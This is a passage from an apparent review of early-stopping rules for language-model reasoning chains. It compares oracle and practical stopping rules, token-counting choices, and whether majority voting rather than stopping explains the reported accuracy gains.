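Agreement between sampled continuations has the same limit. Wang and Zhu sampled eight continuations per problem from the 10% checkpoint, and compared problems the model could solve with problems it had failed in all four original attempts. For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, agreement averaged 98.8% on the solvable problems and 67.1% on the failed ones. For Qwen3-8B on GPQA Diamond, the averages were closer, at 60.5% and 44.8%, and on 4 of the 10 failed questions at least six of the eight continuations agreed.

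### How much accuracy stopping could add

Early stopping is a practical test of these readings. If a reading shows when the model has finished its useful work, a program should be able to stop there and save tokens without losing correct answers. Datta and colleagues saved 500 tokens per question, with a 2% loss in accuracy. Wang and Zhu claim that their method avoids generating most of the chain and raises accuracy by 1 to 5 points.

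Zhou and colleagues estimated the most that stopping early could gain. They calculated how different stopping rules would have performed on 110 chains from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 80 from the 7-billion-parameter model, none of which they had used to develop their methods. An oracle, which knows the correct answer, stopped each chain at its best checkpoint.

| Stopping rule | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
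|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stop | 77.3% | 2,808 | 77.5% | 3,015 |
| Oracle | 79.1% | 1,713 | 80.0% | 1,836 |
| Stop when a trained network predicts harm | 74.5% | 2,624 | 73.8% | 2,767 |
| Vote over checkpoints | 71.8% | 3,087 | 65.0% | 3,315 |
| Stop when successive answers agree | 65.5% | 1,625 | 61.3% | 1,535 |

The oracle gained only 1.8 and 2.5 points, but it saved 39% of the tokens. With so few chains, each gain is just two extra correct answers, and the confidence intervals are 0 to 4.5 and 0 to 6.2 points. The oracle could choose only among checkpoints 512 tokens apart, so denser checkpoints might allow slightly larger gains.

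None of the 44 usable rules tested on the smaller model, or the 21 tested on the larger one, raised accuracy while using fewer tokens. On the smaller model, the rules that saved tokens lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 45.5 points. A 0.9-point loss corresponds to a single chain, so a cautious rule might still be worthwhile for someone who mainly wants to save tokens.

The oracle in the study by Nguyen and colleagues gained much more, about 6 to 11 points on mathematics and science and up to 19 on factual tests. It chose the shortest reasoning budget whose sampled answer was correct, so it benefited from lucky guesses. A model guessing independently on a yes-or-no question at four budgets would be right at least once 94% of the time. One of the factual tests has two possible answers, and several others are multiple-choice. Zhou and colleagues used open-ended mathematics problems and took the most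 probable forced answer, so luck had less influence.

Luck would also make the larger gains harder for a real program to achieve, because the program can't tell which guess is right. Nguyen and colleagues tested ten published methods for stopping early on five models, and none was consistently best. For most methods, the main cause of failure was stopping before the model had a reliable answer. On the factual tests, two of the better methods for mathematics reduced Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy to about 46%, compared with 56.9% after full reasoning and 52.4% with no reasoning.

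### Which tokens to count

A stopping rule can shorten the chain and still use more tokens overall, because taking readings also uses tokens. Nguyen and colleagues therefore counted the tokens in the reasoning, the final answer, any short checks and any temporary answers. They did not count rereading stored text, which makes methods with many checks look slightly more efficient than they would be in practice.

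Zhou and colleagues counted 48 tokens for each forced answer. At one reading every 512 tokens, this adds about 9% to the length of the chain, so a stopping rule has to end the chain noticeably early before it saves any tokens. This overhead also explains why voting over checkpoints used more tokens than letting the model finish. Reading a single answer letter at the same spacing would add only about 0.2%, and a hidden-state probe generates no extra tokens.

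The rule that Wang and Zhu propose requires much more computation. It abandons the original chain once enough of eight free continuations succeed, and returns their most common answer. The claimed saving of 70–78% includes only the tokens left unwritten in the original chain. Wang and Zhu estimate that the total number of tokens on MATH-500 rises to between 3.6 and 5.0 times the length of that chain.

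Even this estimate seems too low. Qwen3-32B's continuations from the 10% checkpoint were about 5% longer than the rest of the original chain, so writing the first tenth and then eight continuations would take .1 + 8 × .9 × 1.05 = 7.7 times as many tokens as the original chain. Every question needs at least this many tokens, because the rule always starts at that checkpoint. Eight complete chains would take only slightly more.

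Wang and Zhu argue that running the continuations in parallel saves time, but on these figures the average continuation would finish about 4% later than the original chain, because it is slightly longer than the remaining text. A program that waited for all eight would usually take even longer.

### Whether stopping or voting explains the gains

Returning the most common of eight answers is a form of voting, which often improves accuracy even without early stopping. If each attempt at a question has a 70% chance of being right, at least five of eight independent attempts will be right 81% of the time. Each continuation also contains about as much further reasoning as the original chain, so the rule doesn't make the model stop early. A gain from the rule is therefore poor evidence that the later reasoning was harmful.

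The reported gains of 1 to 5 points came from the version of the rule that draws continuations at all nine checkpoints, which raised accuracy from 82% to 86% on Qwen3-32B with thinking on. The version that stops at the first checkpoint that passes uses less compute, and it had the same accuracy as the full chain on all four Qwen3 configurations.

Wang and Zhu also chose the threshold on half of the problems and tested it on the other half, which gave gains of 0.4 to 1.8 points on MATH-500. But when they repeated this with 100 random splits for three of the models, average accuracy was within about 0.2 points of the full chain's. The gains on the single split probably came from which problems happened to fall in each half.

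Another problem is that the published formula for triggering a stop counts *correct* continuations, which a program in ordinary use can't identify. Wang and Zhu say that the rule doesn't need the correct answers and that a deployed version would check whether the continuations agree. It isn't entirely clear from the results which version they simulated. In one test on 500 problems, the rule corrected 29 of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers and raised accuracy by 5.8 points, which is exactly 29 problems, so it seems not to have changed any correct answers to wrong ones. That would be much less surprising if the simulation used the correct answers than if it checked only for agreement.

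The researchers report that, in all 29 cases, the original chain had reached the correct answer and then replaced it. This supports their view that further reasoning can do harm. But it doesn't establish that stopping early fixed those answers, because voting could also have outweighed an occasional late mistake.

Their control for voting used eight complete chains written from the bare question, and they report two conflicting results for it. In the main text, this vote scored within 2 points of the lower-compute version of their rule on MATH-500, which suggests that the prefix added little. In a later comparison, it scored 4 to 15 points lower, but that comparison uses the surprisingly low voting scores mentioned earlier, which may reflect an error or a tighter token limit.

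A clearer test would separate the number of attempts from the stopping point. Researchers could first compare the accuracy of one continuation from the point where the rule stops with that of the original chain. They could then compare eight continuations from that point with eight complete chains under the same token limit. If one continuation is no better than the original chain, and the two groups of eight are equally accurate, the gain comes from voting.
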